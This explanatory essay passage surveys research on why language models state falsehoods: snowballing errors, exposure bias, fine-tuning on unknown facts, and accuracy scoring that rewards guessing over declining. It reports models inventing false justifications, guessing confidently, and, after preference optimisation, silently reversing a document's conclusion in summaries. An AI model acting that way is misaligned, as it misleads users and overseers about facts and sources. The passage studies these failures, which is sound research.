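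In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. *Soft bullshit* is speech produced without concern for truth, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. *Hard bullshit* also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions, or whether its design gives it something close enough.

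One objection is that the argument infers too much from the training objective. Probes detect differences between a model's internal states for true and false statements, which would be odd if training had left the model with no information about truth.

Hicks and colleagues have a good answer to the evidence from probes. Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth but doesn't let it affect what he says. A probe shows that a researcher can read some information from a model's activity, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. Gekhman and colleagues' results even fit the accusation of bullshit quite well, since a model whose activity ranks the right answer first but whose output never contains it isn't using that information.

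Interventions are better evidence than probes on this point. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark identified a small group of internal states in Llama 2 that represent whether a simple statement is true. Changing these states could make the model label a true statement false, or a false one true. The model therefore used this information to judge statements, though it may not use it when writing a biography. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do affect whether the model makes a claim, but they respond largely to how familiar a name is, which is a poor indicator of whether the claim is true.

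Training can strengthen the connection between such signals and a model's answers, within limits. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. It then declined 82% of new questions of the first kind. But it declined only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, close to its rate of 29.5% on questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new ones. The model could learn to decline when it was guessing rather than recalling, but it had great difficulty learning to separate true recall from false.

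Complete indifference to truth is too strong a description of models that decline some of the questions they can't answer. It fits associated errors better, since very little in the model's activity seems to distinguish the false answer from a true one. The bullshit thesis also can't explain why a model gets Darwin's birthplace right and Norrby's wrong, because it applies equally to every sentence the model writes.

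## How one false statement leads to others

A model adds every token it writes to its input, so a false statement can affect everything that follows. If a biography opens with the wrong year of birth, nothing in the input marks that year as wrong.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

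Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one token at a time doesn't create errors by itself. But the probability a model assigns to each token depends on the tokens already written, whether they are true or false. For example, the dates in a human-written biography usually agree with one another, so a model learns to prefer dates that fit the earlier ones.

Suppose that Elsa Norrby, the invented botanist, was born in 1868, entered university in 1887, published her first study of mosses in 1899 and died in 1931. The model swaps two digits and writes that she was born in 1886. The next sentence begins "She entered university in". The true year would now make her a student at the age of one, so its probability is close to zero, and the model writes 1905. The sentence after that dates her first study of mosses. The model may have stored the true year, but it would now make her 13 when she published,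 which is unlikely, so the model writes 1912. Finally, it writes "She died in 1931, aged 45." The year of death is correct, but her age is calculated from the false birth year and should be 63.

One wrong date has led to three more false claims, even though the model may have stored all the right dates. The wrong date would not have affected a sentence about her native language, which doesn't depend on her age. In Sun and colleagues' terms, an earlier error strengthens the association with further errors.

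### Answering first and explaining afterwards

The classic study of this effect, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of those flights connects two of the cities. As with the similar questions in HALoGEN, the right answer was always "yes" in the prime number set and "no" in the other two, so a model that answered wrongly could justify its answer only with a false claim, such as a flight that wasn't on the list.

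People usually say yes or no before they explain, and the models did the same. ChatGPT's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of its responses, and GPT-4's in 95.7%. But finding a route takes several steps, and a transformer does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, no transformer can reliably answer large enough versions of the prime and flight questions in a single token. The model therefore has to answer before it has worked out whether the answer is right, and it then continues with an explanation that fits what it said.

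GPT-4 answered, for example, that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. The table shows how often each model answered incorrectly and how often it rejected its own false justification when the researchers asked about it separately.

| Questions | ChatGPT, wrong | ChatGPT, false claim recognised | GPT-4, wrong | GPT-4, false claim recognised |
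|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |

The paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator questions, but its count is 98 of 153, or 64.1%. On average, ChatGPT recognised about two-thirds of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The results for primes are the least convincing, because a model that tended to answer "no" to any question about numbers would wrongly deny that 9,677 is prime and then rightly deny that 13 divides it, without having worked out either. This tendency can't explain the results for flights and senators, where the models had first said "yes".

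When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the average error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. The instruction both delays the answer and gives the model more tokens to compute it, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, the reasoning contained a claim that the model could recognise as false when checking it separately.

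### Models that reason before they answer

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so their first word no longer commits them to an answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the three tests on these models. In *GraphOmni* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 92% to 99% at judging whether a network is connected, a problem similar to the flights. But random guessing scored 66% to 71%, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length first, scored 91% to 96%, so the ability to revise explains only part of the improvement.

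Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested more directly whether earlier errors lead to later ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them in every turn to add one word's number to a running total. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still reduced accuracy even in models with more than 200 billion weights.

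Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for completing the task rather than producing the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. The result therefore shows that a model can ignore errors in earlier turns, but not that it can abandon an error in its current reasoning.

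Falsehoods in the prompt still mislead recent models. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models science and coding questions with added context that was either true or contained a false statement. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false context than with the true context, and 16.9 points lower for GPT-5.2. Part of the gap may exist because the true context helped the models, since the baseline was not the question alone. In several model families, larger models lost more accuracy but also corrected the false statement more often.

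Models seem to have trouble recovering from errors in their reasoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, ran a modern version of the separate-question test on two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. When an answer was wrong, a larger model found the step where the reasoning failed and rewrote any false fact in it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases, the small model answered that question correctly. Some of the original errors may have been random, because a model that usually gets a fact right will sometimes get it wrong in any context.

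Two other studies looked at what happens after the first mistake. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classed 80% to 93% of four models' wrong answers to maths problems as cases where the model rationalised an early mistake instead of correcting it. *TuringSpace* (2026) found that, in failed attempts at visual puzzles, models expressed doubt about an early wrong belief 89.4% of the time but abandoned it only 7.5% of the time. Both studies' figures cover only failures, so they leave out attempts in which a model corrected itself and succeeded.

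*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that when researchers steered a model's internal activity towards a wrong answer, its written reasoning included invented support for that answer. Strong steering also damaged the reasoning in general, which may account for some of the errors.

Longer reasoning is least useful for facts that a model must recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without web access, varying how long they reasoned. For most of the models, more reasoning did not reliably reduce false answers. With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the share of false answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer.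 In one case, the model guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure".

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also report that when the model reasons for longer, wrong answers appear on average 17% of the way through the text instead of 46%. The longer text is eight times as long, so 17% of it is a later point than 46% of the original, and this isn't evidence that the model produces wrong answers sooner. They also observe that the wrong answer keeps recurring, often with invented details, which is better evidence that the reasoning reinforces it.

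### Training on human text and writing from its own

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer, it predicts from text that it wrote itself. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. One odd token could lead the model into text unlike anything in its training data, where it predicts less accurately and so adds more odd tokens.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token when it continues human text, and $R$ its total error when it writes $T$ tokens from its own text. Then

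$$T\epsilon \;\le\; R \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

With an average error of 0.01 per token, the total error over a 100-token text lies between 1, if errors don't accumulate, and 100 in the worst case. In GPT-2, a small early model, the total grew almost with the square of the text's length. It exceeded the lower limit by 61% when the program always took the most probable token and by 39% when it drew tokens at random.

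*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had found a much smaller problem. The researchers had a transformer continue either human-written openings or openings it had written itself. The quality and variety of the continuations differed by less than 1%, and lengthening the openings from 20 to 60 words made almost no difference. Even after an opening with shuffled words, the model soon returned to reasonable text, which the researchers call *self-recovery*.

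Arora and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with those of a second model that stood in for human writers, while He and colleagues mostly measured resemblance to human text. Neither study checked facts, so a biography with a wrong date can do well on both measures.

Zhang and colleagues think exposure bias probably causes snowballing, but snowballing like that in the Norrby example could happen even in a model that continued its own text as well as it continues other people's. "She was born in 1886" is an ordinary sentence, and the model continues it much like a biographer who believed it. Exposure bias better explains text that becomes repetitive.

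### Temperature and the most probable token

Random sampling can start such a chain. If the model gives a wrong year a probability of 2%, the program will occasionally draw it, and the later sentences will then fit that year. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer but, as in the example of Norrby's birthplace, doesn't help if the most probable token is wrong. For two tokens with probabilities $P_a$ and $P_b$ at the ordinary temperature of 1, the ratio at temperature $\tau$ is

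$$\left(\frac{P_a}{P_b}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

In that example, Stockholm, the most probable birthplace, is therefore about 6 times as likely as Växjö, the true one, at a temperature of 1, about 40 times as likely at 0.5, and about 2.5 times as likely at 2. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, a method called *greedy decoding*, so it makes the same false statement every time.

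Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text. Suppose a model is asked whether any senator fits a certain description, and none does. As the first token of its answer, it gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. After "Yes", the probability is spread over many names, so the most probable continuation has only 10%. After "No", one standard sentence has 50%. The most probable text that begins with "Yes" therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, and the most probable one that begins with "No" has 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, but greedy decoding picks "Yes" because it is the more probable first token. *Beam search*, which keeps several partial texts and compares them as they grow, might find the more probable text. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test beam search because OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

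Changing the sampling temperature hardly changed GPT-4's average error rate, which was 83.4% at zero, 82.5% at 0.6 and 81.7% at 0.9. Kim and colleagues compared greedy decoding with four sampled settings. Llama's answers had identical wording only 34% of the time, but their classification agreed 85% of the time.

### Accuracy from the first sentence to the last

Long answers are often less accurate at the end than at the beginning, as they would be if errors compounded. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) divided biographies into fifths and checked the atomic claims in each. Accuracy was highest at the start for models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, and it still declined later in the text when the models could consult retrieved documents. For two Mistral models, the error rate hardly changed, but the number of false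 claims was still higher in the later parts.

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how cleanly a text divides into a true part and a false part. For a text with $N$ claims, where $s_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is supported and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\max_k \; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \le k} s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i > k} (1 - s_i)\right)$$

A text scores 0.83 if 88% of the claims before the best dividing point are supported and 78% of those after it are not. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78. Spataru and colleagues expect a score of about 0.5 from a text with no clear division, but choosing the best dividing point raises the score even when the claims are in random order. Their comparison with shuffled claims is more reliable, and with it they found a significant division in just over 40% of Llama's biographies. The division came early,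 within the first tenth of the claims in 37% of cases, so these texts don't show a slow build-up of errors.

Accuracy doesn't always decline as a text goes on. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of the texts it examined.

Where accuracy declines, a simpler explanation than compounding errors is that the model may state the best-known facts first, as an encyclopedia does, and have only obscure ones left. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They used GPT-4o, which was 94.5% accurate in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% accurate in those of about 500.

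The researchers first had the model write a biography, then changed details in its opening sentence to false ones and had the model continue from there. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The table shows the share of true claims.

| Opening sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
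| With false details | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The later sentences were no less accurate after a false opening. They contained about 60 claims on average, so even one extra false claim per biography would have lowered their accuracy by nearly two points. However, they had slightly fewer claims after a false opening (58.6 against 60.4), and the model may have left out some that would have conflicted with the opening. A change of one year is also much easier to reconcile with later dates than the 18 years in the Norrby example.

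A statistical test supported this result. A claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but the test detected no effect on later claims. Part of that correlation may arise because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence. The length of the preceding text alone didn't matter either. A 200-word section on somebody's career was about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words on another topic came before it.

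Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. The two-topic texts were 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate, even though they were equally long and errors had as much room to accumulate. This fits the idea that the model was running out of facts it could state reliably.

These results come from one model, but they are compatible with the earlier results on snowballing. Most claims in a biography don't depend on one another, so an error in one doesn't affect the rest. But an explanation of why 9,677 isn't prime depends entirely on the first word of the answer, and any such explanation must be false because 9,677 is prime.

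Running out of facts doesn't explain every decline. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that unsupported statements also concentrate near the end of summaries of long documents, even though the documents contain all the facts the model needs. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, false claims became more common in later turns, which the researchers attribute to earlier errors. But another language model wrote the follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, and these questions may have required more obscure details than the opening ones did.

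## How fine-tuning and scoring encourage guessing

Pretraining does little to teach a language model when to decline a question. Post-training can teach this, but it can also teach the model to guess, either by training it to give answers it has no basis for or by scoring "I don't know" as a failure.

### Training a model on facts it doesn't have

People or another model usually write the answers used in instruction tuning, and they may know things that the model in training hasn't stored. If an answer gives Elsa Norrby's birthplace as Växjö, training makes that answer more probable even if nothing the model learned in pretraining supports it. Several researchers suspected that such examples teach a model to state specific facts whether or not it has stored them.

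In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts the model had stored, they collected 170 of its answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was correct. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions and answers that were equal in size but had different proportions of unknown facts.

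The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. When training stopped early, a copy trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions about facts it had firmly known before fine-tuning. After 50 passes, it correctly answered only 55.8%. A copy trained for just as long on firmly known facts still scored 98.4%, so the length of training alone doesn't explain the loss.

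Across all the training sets, a simple formula fitted the accuracy (in per cent) fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on what it knew.

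Another possibility is that learning the new facts damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, began by reproducing the effect in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts they kept out of the training set peaked at 93%, then dropped about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

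They then trained the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the identifiers by no more than 4. If the harm came only from teaching the model to answer without a basis, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy equally. In a smaller test with names of four degrees of realism, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 points for the least realistic names to 10.3 for the most realistic.

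A simplified model of memory explains why resemblance matters. Suppose that the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The score of a country $y$ as the answer for Milan then changes by

$$\Delta z_y = \eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\big)\,\big(k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, each $u$ is the list of numbers for an answer, $\bar{u}$ is the average of these lists weighted by the model's current prediction, and each $k$ is the list that represents a place. The more alike the two places' lists are, the more the training step also pushes Milan towards Greece. The formula correctly predicts which names do more harm, though not how much.

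This is good evidence that interference between similar names causes most of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues tested the model only on questions it had been able to answer. A learned tendency to guess would show up mainly on questions the model could never answer.

The mix of new and already learned facts in the training set also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented people's birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. When every fact of one kind was new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. Including some already learned facts of the same kind limited the drop until the new facts dominated.

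The model's attention to people's names also weakened, and adding a few known facts late in training largely reversed both changes. That fits what Zucchet and colleagues found about attention and recall. But Kaplan and colleagues saw just as much forgetting when they froze the attention layers and trained only the feedforward ones, so the weaker attention may result from changes elsewhere in the network.

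These experiments use a much higher proportion of new facts than ordinary post-training does. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. When they added a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the start. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 already matched their instruction examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on new facts therefore does cause false statements, but the effect is modest and developers can mostly avoid it.

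### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

What does a model do with a question it really can't answer? Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that it falls back on whatever worked for the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The model can't work out the individual answers to those questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning the best blind guess for all of them together:

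$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $s_i$ is the target answer (or the reward) for example $i$, and $P$ is a single set of probabilities that must be used for every unfamiliar question.

They tested this by training Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were split evenly between B and C. Both resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards an even split between B and C.

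Kang and colleagues also trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar questions in the test. When they instead spread the same number of "I don't know" answers over the training questions at random, the model declined about as often whether or not a question was familiar. So a developer has to attach the phrase to questions that the model being trained can't answer, and refusals written for another model are of limited use.

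Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of such training by fine-tuning a model on two versions of a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to it. With the original answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. Most people would prefer the second model for a medical question, but a test that counts only correct answers would rank it lower.

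### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are the main reason false statements persist after post-training. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

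Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, which can't be negative, so guessing never does worse on average than declining. In the Norrby example, "Stockholm" has a 19% probability of being right by the model's own estimate, so guessing it has an expected score of 0.19 points.

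Giving credit for declining changes this. If "I don't know" earns a credit of $t$, the model should answer only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With 75% credit, a model that is 60% sure should decline, because declining earns 0.75 points and answering earns 0.60 on average. A penalty for wrong answers has the same effect. A penalty of $L$ points is equivalent to a credit of

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

so a penalty of 3 also corresponds to 75%. The model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and zero from declining.

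Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while the grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

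Results from two OpenAI models show that accuracy can be misleading. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, although it made nearly four times as many false statements. The researchers then added an instruction to every question, telling the model that only correct answers would count and that it should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini stopped declining almost entirely and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. The two models evidently knew about the same amount and differed in how readily they guessed.

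### Testing a remedy under different scoring

If scoring by accuracy puts honest models at a disadvantage, it should also discourage developers from adopting methods that make models more honest. Kalai and colleagues tested this with a simple method in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

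They tried the remedy on four leading models of early 2026. The table shows the results when the questions included no scoring rule, and then the average score when they included a rule giving half credit for declining. That average is on the equivalent penalty scale, where a wrong answer loses one point and declining earns nothing. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

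| Model | Correct, without and with remedy | Wrong, without and with remedy | Score with half credit offered for declining, without and with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The remedy removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but every model also lost some correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy for all four models, but would adopt it if the scoring included the penalty.

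The researchers recommend *open rubrics*, meaning that each question should state how the test scores wrong answers and declining. Models scored higher with the remedy than without it at every penalty, including zero, but at zero the researchers used a different remedy, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined. At a penalty of 1, the original remedy also raised scores when the questions said nothing about scoring, so the change in ranking comes from the penalty rather than from telling the models about it. Telling them does let them adjust to the scoring. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 without the remedy scored 0.05 when the questions didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when they did.

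The adjustment was far from complete. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero on the penalty scale when declining earned 75% or 90% credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for each wrong answer. They would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means more than one wrong answer for every three right ones, even though the instructions implied that a model should answer only when at least 75% sure.

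These results show which kind of scoring favours a remedy. They don't show that scoring made the models guess in the first place, since nobody trained a model in the experiment. To conclude that, we must also assume that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their accuracy on such tests, and so select for guessing. This is plausible, and Kalai and colleagues are well placed to know, as most of them worked at OpenAI. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, so developers don't always choose by accuracy.

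Kang and colleagues had already supplied some of the missing evidence on a small scale. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining cost 3 points in one version and nothing in the other. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

A blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 one model received for saying "I don't know" but worse than the zero the other received. As the questions became less familiar, the model penalized for declining increasingly guessed at random, and the other increasingly declined. The models differed only in the reward for declining, so that reward must have caused the difference in behavior. The result also counts against the strongest form of Ackermann and Emanuilov's objection that incentives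 can't teach a transformer when to decline, though both models had to learn only a narrow task.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Developers often train reasoning models with the same kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives a model no reward for a wrong answer to a maths problem, and none for answering "this can't be solved". These scores directly change the model's weights, so the argument that scoring encourages guessing doesn't depend on how developers interpret leaderboards.

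Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect with maths problems that are unanswerable because they are ambiguous or lack necessary information. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined these problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the models largely regained the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. They also became better at declining factual questions. These results suggest that the lack of any reward for declining is a likely cause and is easy to fix.

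Other studies in 2025 found that reasoning models made more false statements than comparable models without such training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises several of them and notes that the problem is most visible on simple questions that need little reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) attributes the problem to incomplete training. Models trained with only reinforcement learning, or only fine-tuning on examples, could make more factual errors than ordinary models, while combining the two reduced errors. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, describes three typical failures, in which the model repeats a flawed step in a loop, gives an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, or is overconfident about facts it has only partly learned. It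 concludes that evidence that reasoning models make more false statements is growing, but that researchers still disagree about fully trained models.

Separating the effect of the training from the effect of longer reasoning is useful because users can often adjust how much the same model reasons. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond when they lack the relevant knowledge, found higher error rates in reasoning models than in others. More reasoning by the same model did not raise the rate, and gpt-oss-20b did better at the medium setting than at the low one. Zhao, Hooi and Ng had found the opposite for this model on SimpleQA. The newer result is hard to interpret because the model's reasoning often ran past the length limit at the higher settings.

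*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' claims against an artificial world in which the truth is known. GPT-5.5 made false claims 4.8% of the time without reasoning and 4.8% to 5.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 7.2% of the time without reasoning and 7.7% to 8.1% with it. Nearly all of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest reasoning setting. These results suggest that longer reasoning makes little overall difference in recent models, though the test supplies the facts and so doesn't measure guessing from memory.

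How often a model guesses evidently depends more on the details of its training than on whether it reasons. Results from 2026 don't support a general claim that reasoning models guess more. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 rarely gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.1 gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined under 3%.

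### Summaries that contradict their source

Post-training can also cause false statements that have nothing to do with missing knowledge. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, gave models documents to summarise that reported the conclusion of a large study. Each of the 940 documents came in two versions, identical except that the conclusion agreed with what models generally accept in one and contradicted it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the conclusion unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The measure is

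$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful}_{\text{agreeing}} - \text{faithful}_{\text{contradicting}}$$

The gap was positive for all 22 models and training stages they tested, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. It was close to zero on subjects where a model has no firm view, such as open political questions.

The researchers tracked some open models through post-training. For Tulu 3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after instruction tuning and 31.2 after *direct preference optimization*, a common preference-alignment method. Among summaries of safety-related documents, the share that reversed the document's conclusion without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. For example, if a document concluded that a safe vaccine was dangerous, such a summary would report that the document had found it safe.

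Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model changes what the text says instead of inventing something new. The reader still ends up with a false statement about what the study said, even though the vaccine is safe. The gap also counts refusals, which aren't false statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related documents it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the conclusion only 1.3% of the time.

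Safety training, which teaches models not to spread harmful claims, accounts for only a small part of the gap. When the researchers repeated the post-training of an 8-billion-weight model without the safety data, faithfulness on safety-related documents improved by 7.5 points, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Changing the preference data had a larger effect. In one run, the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred one, and the gap halved from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Instructing models to be faithful helped most of them but made five out of fifteen worse.

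In practice, models may rarely reverse a claim outright. When seven models summarized 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, their summaries were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time, nearly always because they softened the claim. Only two of the 4,592 responses reversed it.

### Training that reduces false statements

Post-training also removes many false statements. Assistants repeat fewer myths than base models of similar ability, and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to guess when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The tendency to guess already exists before post-training, since base models also guess and the H-Neurons that Gao and colleagues linked to false answers form during pretraining.

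When a model writes a longer text such as a biography, it should usually leave out details it isn't sure of rather than say "I don't know." Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 2 points for every true claim in a biography or plot summary and subtracted 3 for every false one. Checking each claim in these longer texts against Wikipedia was too slow, so they trained a *reward model*, a second network that predicts the score.

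A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. The first reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which could state more facts correctly than Llama. Its training data therefore contained many high scores for claims it could not assess, and it learned to score unfamiliar claims high in general. Reinforcement learning then rewarded some of the made-up claims it was supposed to remove. The second reward model learned from texts by Llama itself. The claims unfamiliar to this reward model were mostly ones Llama had made up, so it learned to score them low.

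| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
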